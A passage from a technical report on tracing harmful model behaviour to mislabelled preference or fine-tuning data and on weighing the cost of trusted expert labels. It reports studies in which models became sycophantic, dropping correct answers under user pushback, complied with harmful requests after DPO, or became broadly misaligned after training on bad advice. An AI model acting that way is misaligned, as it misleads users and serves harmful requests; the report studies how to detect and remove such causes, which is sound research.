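Both bias experiments used reference pairs that targeted a particular error. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tried more generally to remove any training pairs that lowered accuracy. They used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from a dataset in which people had compared two summaries of the same text. Their 100 reference pairs were a random sample with ordinary crowd labels.

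The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter language model as the reward model and conjugate gradients to compute influence. The pairs with the most harmful scores were then removed and the model was retrained. Removing 10% of pairs raised accuracy the most, by 1.5% over training on the full dataset, but this gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, sampling error alone can shift measured accuracy by about 3 points either way. Removing 15% gave about the same accuracy as using all the data.

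To save computation, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias discarded the original texts, so the reward model received only the two summaries. It could learn that people prefer clear writing, but it couldn't check whether a summary was accurate. A label that wrongly favoured a fluent but inaccurate summary would therefore look correct. Nobody inspected the removed pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how many had wrong labels.

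Dropping the Hessian from influence functions, which leaves gradient similarity, changed the results here, unlike in the earlier test on MNIST. Gradient similarity was no better than random removal at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it ranked most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%.

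Accuracy may also be a poor way to measure the benefit of cleaner labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on Anthropic-HH with up to half of the labels swapped at random. As more labels were swapped, the reward margin shrank, but pairwise accuracy changed much less. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average margin of a small model, and swapping about 33% halved that of a larger one. A method could therefore remove many wrong labels without raising accuracy much.

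In the same experiment, swapping half the labels left them with no information about which response was better, yet the correlation between the reward model's scores and response length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39. A reward model that scores long responses higher therefore does not prove that the labellers preferred them, which makes length bias in the labels harder to find.

### A harmful behaviour traced to mislabelled pairs

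Newer work starts with something a trained model does wrong and looks for the preference pairs responsible. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2, a language model from AllenAI, which publishes the model's training data. OLMo 2's DPO stage used 378,341 preference pairs. The labels came from GPT-4o rather than people. It graded responses from 20 language models, and the top response for each prompt became the preferred one.

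After DPO, the model sometimes answered harmful requests it would otherwise refuse when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. This happened in 7.6% of responses to the test prompts, compared with almost none before DPO.

The method compares activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour and averaged the difference in activations between a harmful and a harmless response to each. They then computed the same difference between the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the average in direction. The responses to the 150 prompts serve as trusted comparisons, except that they show the unwanted behaviour.

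The researchers then removed the top-ranked pairs or swapped their labels, and repeated the whole DPO stage. They compared their method with LESS, with a language model that rated how toxic each response was, and with random selection. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on a separate set of 120 prompts.

| | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
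|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| LESS (gradients) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Activations | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |

Many of the top-ranked pairs involved harmful requests where GPT-4o had preferred the response that complied over the one that refused. A careful expert would reverse these labels, so they are systematic errors in the ordinary sense. Attribution found enough of them that removing them reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%.

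The best method depends on how many pairs someone is willing to change. Simple toxicity ratings worked best when the researchers removed 3,000 pairs, and activations worked best when they removed 30,000. Ranking the whole dataset by activations cost about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the toxicity ratings.

Swapping 30,000 randomly chosen labels cut harmful responses by about a third, so part of the benefit of swapping does not depend on finding the right pairs. Swapping 30,000 labels also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 72.5% to between 68% and 69%, whichever method was used to choose them, while removal did not lower accuracy.

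Responses from a few of the 20 source models appeared unusually often among the top-ranked pairs. Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair whose preferred response came from any of four of these models. This produced the largest improvement, reducing the harmful rate to as little as 1.2%. As in the Bing case, the flagged examples were most useful as clues to a fault in how the data were produced.

### When no single pair looks wrong

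*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied the same approach to sycophancy in OLMo 3, a later model, without success. Blank, Ying and colleagues asked factual questions that the model could answer correctly, then objected to the answer. The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% afterwards. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs did not reduce the rate after DPO.

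Nothing in the pairs explains the change. Only 4% had more than one turn, and only 11 pairs in the whole dataset contained a factual correction by the user. When exactly one response endorsed a user's false claim, that response was preferred only about 11% of the time.

The cause seems to be how the developers built the data. For about half the pairs, a large language model wrote every preferred response and a much smaller one wrote every rejected response. The large model usually wrote better answers, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection. DPO pushes a model towards whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones, and this apparently included the tendency to give in. Reversing all the labels in this part of the data cut the rate to 0.6%, but would also teach the model to prefer worse answers.

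An expert checking these pairs one by one would find almost nothing to correct, so ordinary trusted comparisons could not expose the problem. Blank and colleagues estimate that a developer could discard more than 70% of the dataset without reducing the sycophancy. They recommend pairing models that are about equally sycophantic instead.

The failed search did not exactly repeat the earlier method. Blank and colleagues computed the activations for the new behaviour with the model after DPO, whereas Xiao and Aranguri used the model before DPO throughout because that had worked better. Even so, the sycophancy grew steadily with the number of randomly chosen pairs, as one would expect if the cause is spread across the data.

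Sycophancy may also start before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at successive stages of training in several open models. Most of it was already present after the models had learned from general text and example responses, and preference training often made little difference. Correcting preference labels could not remove sycophancy learned before preference training.

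### Harmful examples and influential examples

A model can pick up bad behaviour from ordinary fine-tuning examples as well as from preference pairs. A model fine-tuned on bad advice on a narrow subject may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 5,900 examples of bad advice and used influence scores to find which contributed most.

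A model trained on all the bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples lowered this to about 40%. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% made little difference. These differences, with 12 training runs behind each result, show that the ranking was informative, but it did not isolate a small set of examples responsible for the misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced about as much misalignment as training on all of them.

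Paulo and colleagues also mixed bad and good advice in equal parts. A safety classifier separated the two with an AUC of 0.9998, while influence scores reached 0.917. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by the classifier. The best method for finding wrong examples may therefore not be the best for finding the most harmful ones, so an auditor has to decide which to look for.

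The influence scores also depended on the model. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, but for some datasets the correlation between different models was negative. Scores computed on one model were usually less effective at selecting data for another. The researchers could not explain why particular examples mattered. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but filtering on those qualities worked less well than filtering by influence.

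Influence scores often favour training examples that share words with the test item. To reduce this, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the loss on test examples with the strength of a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". The user has to name the trait first. On four datasets in which half the examples were flawed, filtering by the trait direction changed the retrained models' behaviour more than filtering by ordinary influence functions did. A shortcut that needs no gradients was comparable to influence functions in many cases and took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of 1,161.

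### Attribution in reinforcement learning

When a language model learns from a reward model, tracing a behaviour back to a preference label takes two steps. The first is to find the rollouts (responses the model wrote and received scores for during training) that led to the behaviour, and the second is to find the labels behind those scores. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested the first step with a behaviour whose cause was known.

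He trained a small language model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first with ten worked examples and then by giving extra reward to some early rollouts that contained the answer. In a closely matched earlier experiment, he had removed the rollouts with extra reward and retrained, and the model gave that answer 15 to 35 percentage points less often. Removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect, so the rollouts with extra reward were a real cause of the behaviour.

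The gradient-based methods mostly detected the training steps in which the model was learning something, because the extra reward had made the gradients larger. Their top-ranked rollouts included the ones they were meant to find more than four times as often as chance would predict. But ranking steps by gradient size, without reference to any behaviour, did about as well, and it matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. Among the steps in which the model was learning something, no method did noticeably better than chance, partly because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient.

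Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response, using new responses from saved versions of the model. After he corrected for how fluent the responses were, the direction of the gradient identified the behaviour in two of the three runs. But when he generated another set of responses from one of those two models, the result fell back to near chance. Only the gradient of the trigger word, measured where it occurred in real responses, gave a signal in all three runs. Over a whole response, the many other words obscured that signal.

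## What trusted items cost and what the same money could buy

An expert who checks a comparison to make it a trusted item could have spent the time correcting a training label instead. Trusted items are therefore worth buying only if they help find more labelling errors, or produce a better model, than spending the same money in other ways.

### How many reference pairs a search needs

The main length-bias experiment by Min and colleagues used 2,629 reference pairs, more than most experts could check. They repeated the search with smaller reference sets, averaging the AUC over five trials at each size. The AUC levelled off at about 50 pairs for length bias and about 100 for sycophancy. In the simulation with Alice and Bob, 50 of Alice's comparisons were enough to improve Bob's labelling.

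Such small numbers are plausible because the search uses the reference pairs only through their combined gradient. Once that gradient points in roughly the right direction, adding more pairs changes the ranking very little. But the AUC measures the whole ranking, and an inspector usually reads only the top. People checked only the items flagged using the full reference sets, so the experiments don't show whether 50 pairs would have put as many real errors in the top 100.

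Collecting 50 suitable pairs also takes more than 50 comparisons. The length reference set contained only pairs in which the shorter response had won, and someone has to judge each pair to find out whether it qualifies. The crowd preferred the shorter response in 43% of the held-out pairs. If an expert preferred it about as often, they would have to judge about 116 pairs to get 50.

The two responses differed in sycophancy score in only 321 of the 1,071 held-out pairs, and the less sycophantic one won in 171 of those. If a language model first discarded the pairs with equal scores, an expert would need to make about 190 comparisons to get 100 reference pairs. The leftover comparisons are still useful, because Min and colleagues report that the complete held-out set, with winners of both kinds, also detected the biases, though less well than the targeted sets.

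### Reference pairs from another dataset

Reusing existing expert comparisons could save a developer money, but it gave worse results in a test by Min and colleagues. They used 145 pairs from HelpSteer2 in which the shorter response had the higher helpfulness score, while the training data still came from Anthropic-HH. The AUC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.620.

The smaller number of pairs is unlikely to be the reason, since 50 pairs from the original dataset had been enough. The two datasets differ in content. HelpSteer2 prompts come from real ChatGPT users and range from just "c#" to instructions with many steps, while Anthropic-HH prompts are mostly simple questions. The HelpSteer2 responses were also written by a newer language model. Gradients from such different conversations may have little in common even when the same bias affects both.

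The borrowed comparisons gave an AUC of 0.620, hardly better than the 0.616 that Min and colleagues got when they ranked pairs by the reward model's confidence, which needs no reference pairs. For the full benefit, experts would have to judge prompts and responses from the same source as the training data, and a new source may require a new trusted set.

The reference pairs could also serve as worked examples for a language model that judges the labels directly. Min and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro between 3 and 50 examples, and it did best with 3. A current model might make better use of them.

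### A break-even rule

Suppose a share $p$ of all labels is wrong, and an inspector checks $K$ flagged examples with enrichment $E$. The inspector finds $KpE$ errors. Finding the same number by checking random examples would take $KE$ inspections, so flagging saves $K(E-1)$ of them. If $C$ is the cost of the trusted set, measured in random inspections, the trusted set pays for itself when

$$C < K(E - 1)$$

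Min and colleagues surveyed real labels and found 47 errors among 100 flagged pairs and 13 among 100 random ones, so $E$ is 3.6 and the saving is about 262 inspections. At equal prices, the saving would pay for 50 trusted items, including the 116 comparisons needed to get them, but not for the 2,629 pairs the search actually used. If an expert's check costs as much as ten ordinary inspections, the saving pays for only 26 trusted items.

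These figures are rough because they come from two samples of 100. The 95% confidence interval for the enrichment runs from about 2.1 to 6.3, which corresponds to saving between about 110 and 530 inspections.

The saving also depends on how far down the list the inspector reads. The table shows the rule applied to the survey and to the earlier experiments with reversed labels, where the inspector reads until finding 80% of those labels.

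| | Flags checked | Enrichment | Inspections saved | Trusted items this would buy at ten inspections each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, real errors | 100 | 3.6 | 262 | 26 |
| Sycophancy, real errors | 100 | 1.7 | 67 | 6 |
| Length, reversed labels | 5,500 | 2.2 | 6,500 | 650 |
| Sycophancy, reversed labels | 7,800 | 1.5 | 4,200 | 420 |

In the long inspections, enrichment is lower but the saving is much larger. At equal prices it would pay for all 2,629 length pairs. Guo's formula for precision and recall shows why. With $n$ examples in the dataset, recall $c$ and a share $f$ flagged, $K = fn$ and $E = c/f$, so

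$$K(E-1) = n(c - f)$$

The saving keeps growing as long as the next flagged examples contain more errors than random ones would. A large trusted set can therefore be worth buying for a developer who will inspect thousands of labels, but not for one who will inspect only a hundred. For sycophancy, checking only 100 flags saves 67 inspections, which doesn't cover the cost of even the 100 reference pairs at which detection levelled off.

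The rule requires only the ratio of two prices, but that ratio varies widely. Choosing the better answer to a question about board games takes a moment, but checking a long program may take an expert hours. Anyone applying the rule should first time both kinds of check on their own data.

### Computing, reuse and the value of an error

The rule ignores the cost of computing. For 100,000 preference pairs, Min and colleagues' method took 11.1 hours to compute and compress the gradients, then 92 seconds to calculate the influence scores. DataInf without the compression took 28.8 hours. Computing the gradients takes nearly all of the time, but it only has to be done once for each model and dataset. A developer who suspects a second bias can reuse the stored gradients and compute new ones only for the new reference pairs.

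Reusing trusted items also lowers their cost per batch. If the same crowd workers keep labelling similar prompts, one trusted set can help check several batches. But the HelpSteer2 result shows that the set loses most of its value once the data change too much.

The rule also counts every error equally, although errors in one direction can do more harm than random slips. If flagged errors share a cause, a developer may also be able to fix labels that nobody has inspected, for instance by rewriting the labelling instructions or discarding one worker's output. For both reasons, 47 errors found by searching for length bias may be worth more than 47 found at random.

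Random inspection, however, gives an estimate of the total error rate, which inspecting flagged examples does not. Thirteen errors in 100 random pairs imply that roughly 8 to 21% of all labels are wrong, which helps a developer decide whether to search further. Starting with a small random sample is therefore a cheap way to learn whether a trusted set is worth having. If an expert checks the sample and the developer keeps it out of training, the pairs can also serve as trusted items, which reduces the cost of building the rest of the set.

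### Buying labels to train on

A developer who wants a better model more than a cleaner dataset can spend the money on training labels instead. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between a few accurate labels and many unreliable ones. They used binary text classification tasks, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. The unreliable labels came from a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters first on these labels and then on the accurate ones.

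Mallen and Belrose price an accurate label at \$1 and a cheap one at \$0.10. The dollar here is a made-up unit, and they have in mind problems where a single expert label costs orders of magnitude more. The table shows the best accuracy for each budget and the mix of labels that achieved it.

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 60% | 100% |
| \$65 | 70% | 100% |
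| \$257 | 77% | 90% |
| \$1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| \$4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, all the money should go on cheap labels, because the model can still learn from more of them. With a medium budget, a mixture works best, because the model has learned most of what it can from the cheap labels and the accurate ones can then correct its mistakes. With a large budget, accurate labels alone are enough. At \$257, nine in ten labels were cheap, so at these prices the money was split about evenly between the two kinds. At \$1,025, only about 4% of the money went on cheap labels.

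Fifty trusted items at \$1 each would fall in the range where accurate labels are a poor purchase for training, but they could still be worth buying to find errors, since a search uses them to rank thousands of other labels. Mallen and Belrose did not test this use of their accurate labels, and Min and colleagues did not report results for training a reward model directly on the reference pairs. Without a test of both uses, nobody can tell which use of 50 expert comparisons improves a reward model more.

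Some features of the experiment could make cheap labels look better than they would be for preference data. The tasks had known answers, and the larger model was already capable enough in the subject to overcome some of the mistakes in the cheap labels. If crowd workers share a preference for long answers, buying ten times as many of their comparisons would only strengthen that preference in the reward model.

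The number of accurate examples needed also depends on the size of the model. On a test of general knowledge, 1,024 accurate examples did not reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, but 256 were enough to bring out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten examples, though Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's training and fine-tuning service may explain part of that result. If the pattern holds for preferences, larger reward models would need fewer expert comparisons, and training directly on those comparisons would become more attractive.

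They also tested whether choosing which examples get an accurate label helps. After training a model on the cheap labels, they bought accurate ones for the examples it was least certain about. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of \$257 but made no difference at the other budgets. This method is a doubtful way to choose trusted items for exposing a shared bias. A reward model that has learned the bias gives the wrong response a clearly higher score, so the pairs it is uncertain about are mostly other pairs.

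### Reward models and language models as checkers

Several methods find suspect preference labels without trusted items, by using other models to compare the responses. Yeh and colleagues used their committee of eight reward models this way. They flipped a label when all eight models disagreed with it, and they removed a pair from the harmless part when no more than three models agreed with its label. They kept the other disputed pairs, because these often reflected real differences in taste.

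A language model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of its comparisons with one trained on the original data, as judged by GPT-4o on 100 prompts. Because ties count as successes, an equally good model would also score above 50%. The model trained on cleaned data predicted 83% of the preferences in its test set, against 72% for the model trained on the original data. But the first model's test set had apparently been cleaned too, in which case the two figures are not comparable.

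*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) gives a fairer comparison of 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. Yeh and Li trained the same model on each cleaned dataset and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The table gives the average score for some of the methods. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
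|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o as judge: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o as judge: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward models trained on the same data: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Keep only the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

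Removing the pairs whose labels most of six public reward models disagreed with gave the highest score on every dataset. Flipping those labels instead was worse each time, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it halved the score. Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the pairs the models had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping cannot repair such pairs, and it turned some of the other flagged labels from correct to wrong.

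Cleaning with reward models trained on the dataset under inspection did little better than no cleaning, as one would expect if the models learn the dataset's systematic errors. The public reward models were trained on other data, so, like trusted items, they provide information from outside the labelling process. They may also be biased, though, and a developer who removes every label that conflicts with their scores will bring the dataset closer to those biases.

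GPT-4o did worse as a judge than the committee of six reward models. When both responses were harmful, GPT-4o still had to choose one, so it kept about half of these pairs by chance. The reward models often disagreed with each other in such cases, so those pairs were removed. The version of GPT-4o tested dates from May 2024, so its result is weak evidence about current language models.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution about the others. The method in that row keeps the 6,000 prompts to which a language model assigns the most topic tags, without using the preference labels. It still did clearly better than no cleaning on two datasets, so a higher score after cleaning can come from better prompts rather than from fewer wrong labels. None of the 13 methods removed pairs at random, a comparison that would have shown how much of the gain depends on choosing the right pairs.

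Yeh and Li acknowledge they could not measure how many wrong labels each method caught, or how many correct ones it removed, because nobody knows the right labels. They suggest a benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels. Trusted items can therefore also be used to evaluate a detection method. An expert who checks 100 pairs that a committee flagged and 100 random ones can estimate the committee's enrichment on the developer's own data, without an influence calculation.

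### Comparing each label with similar examples

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, use a language model in another way. They measure how its opinion of a label changes after it has seen a similar example. For a dataset such as Anthropic-HH, the method works as follows:

1. Find the 15 training pairs with the most similar prompts.
2. Show the language model the pair and record the probability it gives to the response that the human labeller chose.
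3. Repeat this 15 times, each time placing one of the similar pairs and its label before the question.
4. Average the changes in the logarithm of the probability, and compare this average with those of the similar pairs.
5. Flag the pairs whose result is unusually low or unusually high.

An unusually low result means the label looked ordinary until the model was shown how people had labelled similar prompts. An unusually high one usually means the model gave the label a very low probability from the start, and the similar pairs raised it only somewhat. Song and colleagues then paired each flagged example with the similar example that contradicted it most, and asked Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro whether either label was reversed.

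In Anthropic-HH, 8,500 of 160,800 pairs were flagged. Gemini judged 32.4% of the flagged labels to be wrong, 2.2 times the 14.9% rate for random ones. In HelpSteer2, it confirmed errors in 18 of 70 flagged cases and 4 of 70 others, a ratio of 4.5, but from a much smaller sample. No expert checked any of these results. Scoring all of Anthropic-HH took 9.7 hours on one GPU, while a version of TracIn would have needed about 100 hours.

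The weak point is the arbiter, the model that judges whether a label is wrong. When Song and colleagues gave pairs from the test data to two language models besides Gemini, all three agreed on only 48% of them. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test data, but all three models confirmed only 38. A strict arbiter finds more errors among both flagged and random labels, so it need not distort the enrichment. But if the model that flags labels and the model that judges them share a bias, the enrichment will look higher than it is.

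The benefit for the trained model was small. Song and colleagues repaired the data by flipping 2,890 labels and deleting 974 pairs. A model trained with DPO on the repaired data reached 69.0% accuracy on the test pairs, compared with 68.5% for one trained on the original data. Deleting nearly all of the flagged pairs without consulting Gemini gave 68.8%, so consulting it added little. Each figure comes from a single training run. They also report gains of 3.1 and 3.5 points on test labels that they had identified as wrong and flipped, but these amount to three pairs out of 97 and five out of 142.

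The training run on the original data suggests why the gain was so small. The model agreed with only 41% of the labels that Gemini had confirmed as wrong, compared with 71% of a set of clean labels. For most of the wrong labels, it had learned to prefer the other response because most of the remaining data supported it. So the method mainly found errors that the rest of the dataset already outweighed, and correcting them changed little. The method is less suited to systematic errors. If labellers preferred the longer answer in most similar pairs, the examples shown to the language model would make a wrong label look more plausible.

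A free method of this kind still raises the standard that trusted items have to meet. If it has enrichment $E_0$, then the trusted set has to beat that instead of random inspection, and the break-even rule becomes

$$C < K\left(\frac{E}{E_0} - 1\right)$$

With $E = 3.6$ for the length search, $E_0 = 2.2$ and 100 flags to check, the saving falls from 262 inspections to about 66. That still covers 50 trusted items if each costs the same as an inspection, but not the 116 comparisons needed to collect them. $E$ and $E_0$ are only roughly comparable, because people judged the errors in one case and a language model judged them in the other. Comparing them also favours the trusted items, because that survey covered the top 0.7% of the ranking and Song and colleagues flagged 5%. The case for trusted items is stronger when the data has a bias that free methods cannot detect.

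### When experts make mistakes too

Experts are often unsure about preferences, so the trusted labels, which this report has so far treated as correct, may be wrong. When two researchers rated responses for sycophancy in the work of Min and colleagues, their kappa was only 0.40, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three people who rechecked labels for Yeh and colleagues reached fair to moderate agreement, which conventionally means roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

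An influence search can tolerate some random mistakes in the trusted set. When the reward margin of a trusted pair is close to zero, a correct label and a wrong one give equal and opposite gradients. If a share $e$ of the trusted labels is wrong at random, the average gradient keeps its direction but is multiplied by $1 - 2e$. The variation from pair to pair stays about the same, so the search needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs for an equally clear signal.

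| Share of trusted labels that are wrong | Pairs needed to match 50 perfect ones |
|---|---|
| 5% | 62 |
| 10% | 78 |
| 20% | 139 |
| 30% | 313 |
| 40% | 1,250 |

This may be why unchecked crowd labels worked as reference pairs for Min and colleagues. By the same reasoning, an expert who is wrong 5% of the time is worth at most 2.25 times the price of a crowd worker who is wrong 20% of the time. Paying the expert ten times as much would make sense only if the crowd worker were wrong more than about 36% of the time.

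By the same calculation, judging many pairs once is also better than judging a few pairs repeatedly. If each judgement is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong in 10.4% of cases, and the resulting pair is worth 0.63 of a perfect one. Three different pairs with one judgement each are together worth 1.08 perfect pairs. Repeated judgements are worth the money for DUTI, however, because it gives each trusted item so much weight that a single wrong one can cause many false flags.

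All of this assumes that the mistakes are independent. If crowd workers favour long answers, buying more of their comparisons will only add support for the wrong result, and it is worth paying an expert without that bias many times what they charge. Experts can also share a bias, and a majority vote among them will then reproduce it.

A developer could keep only the pairs on which several experts agree. This removes some mistakes and most questions of taste, but it tends to leave the easy pairs, which are little help in finding the reward model's errors. Asking experts for their reasons, as Yeh and colleagues did with their checkers, helps the developer tell hard questions with a right answer from matters of preference, and pay for another opinion only on the hard questions.

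In some technical work, experts are more likely to err in one direction than the other. Mallen and Belrose give the example of software with subtle security flaws, for which good labels would be extremely expensive. An expert who reports a flaw can often demonstrate it, but an expert who finds none may have missed one. Labels of "secure" are therefore less reliable than labels of "insecure", and a trusted set that contains many missed flaws could lead the search to flag correct training labels. A trusted set of only demonstrated flaws would avoid this problem, but a model could fit it by calling all software insecure.
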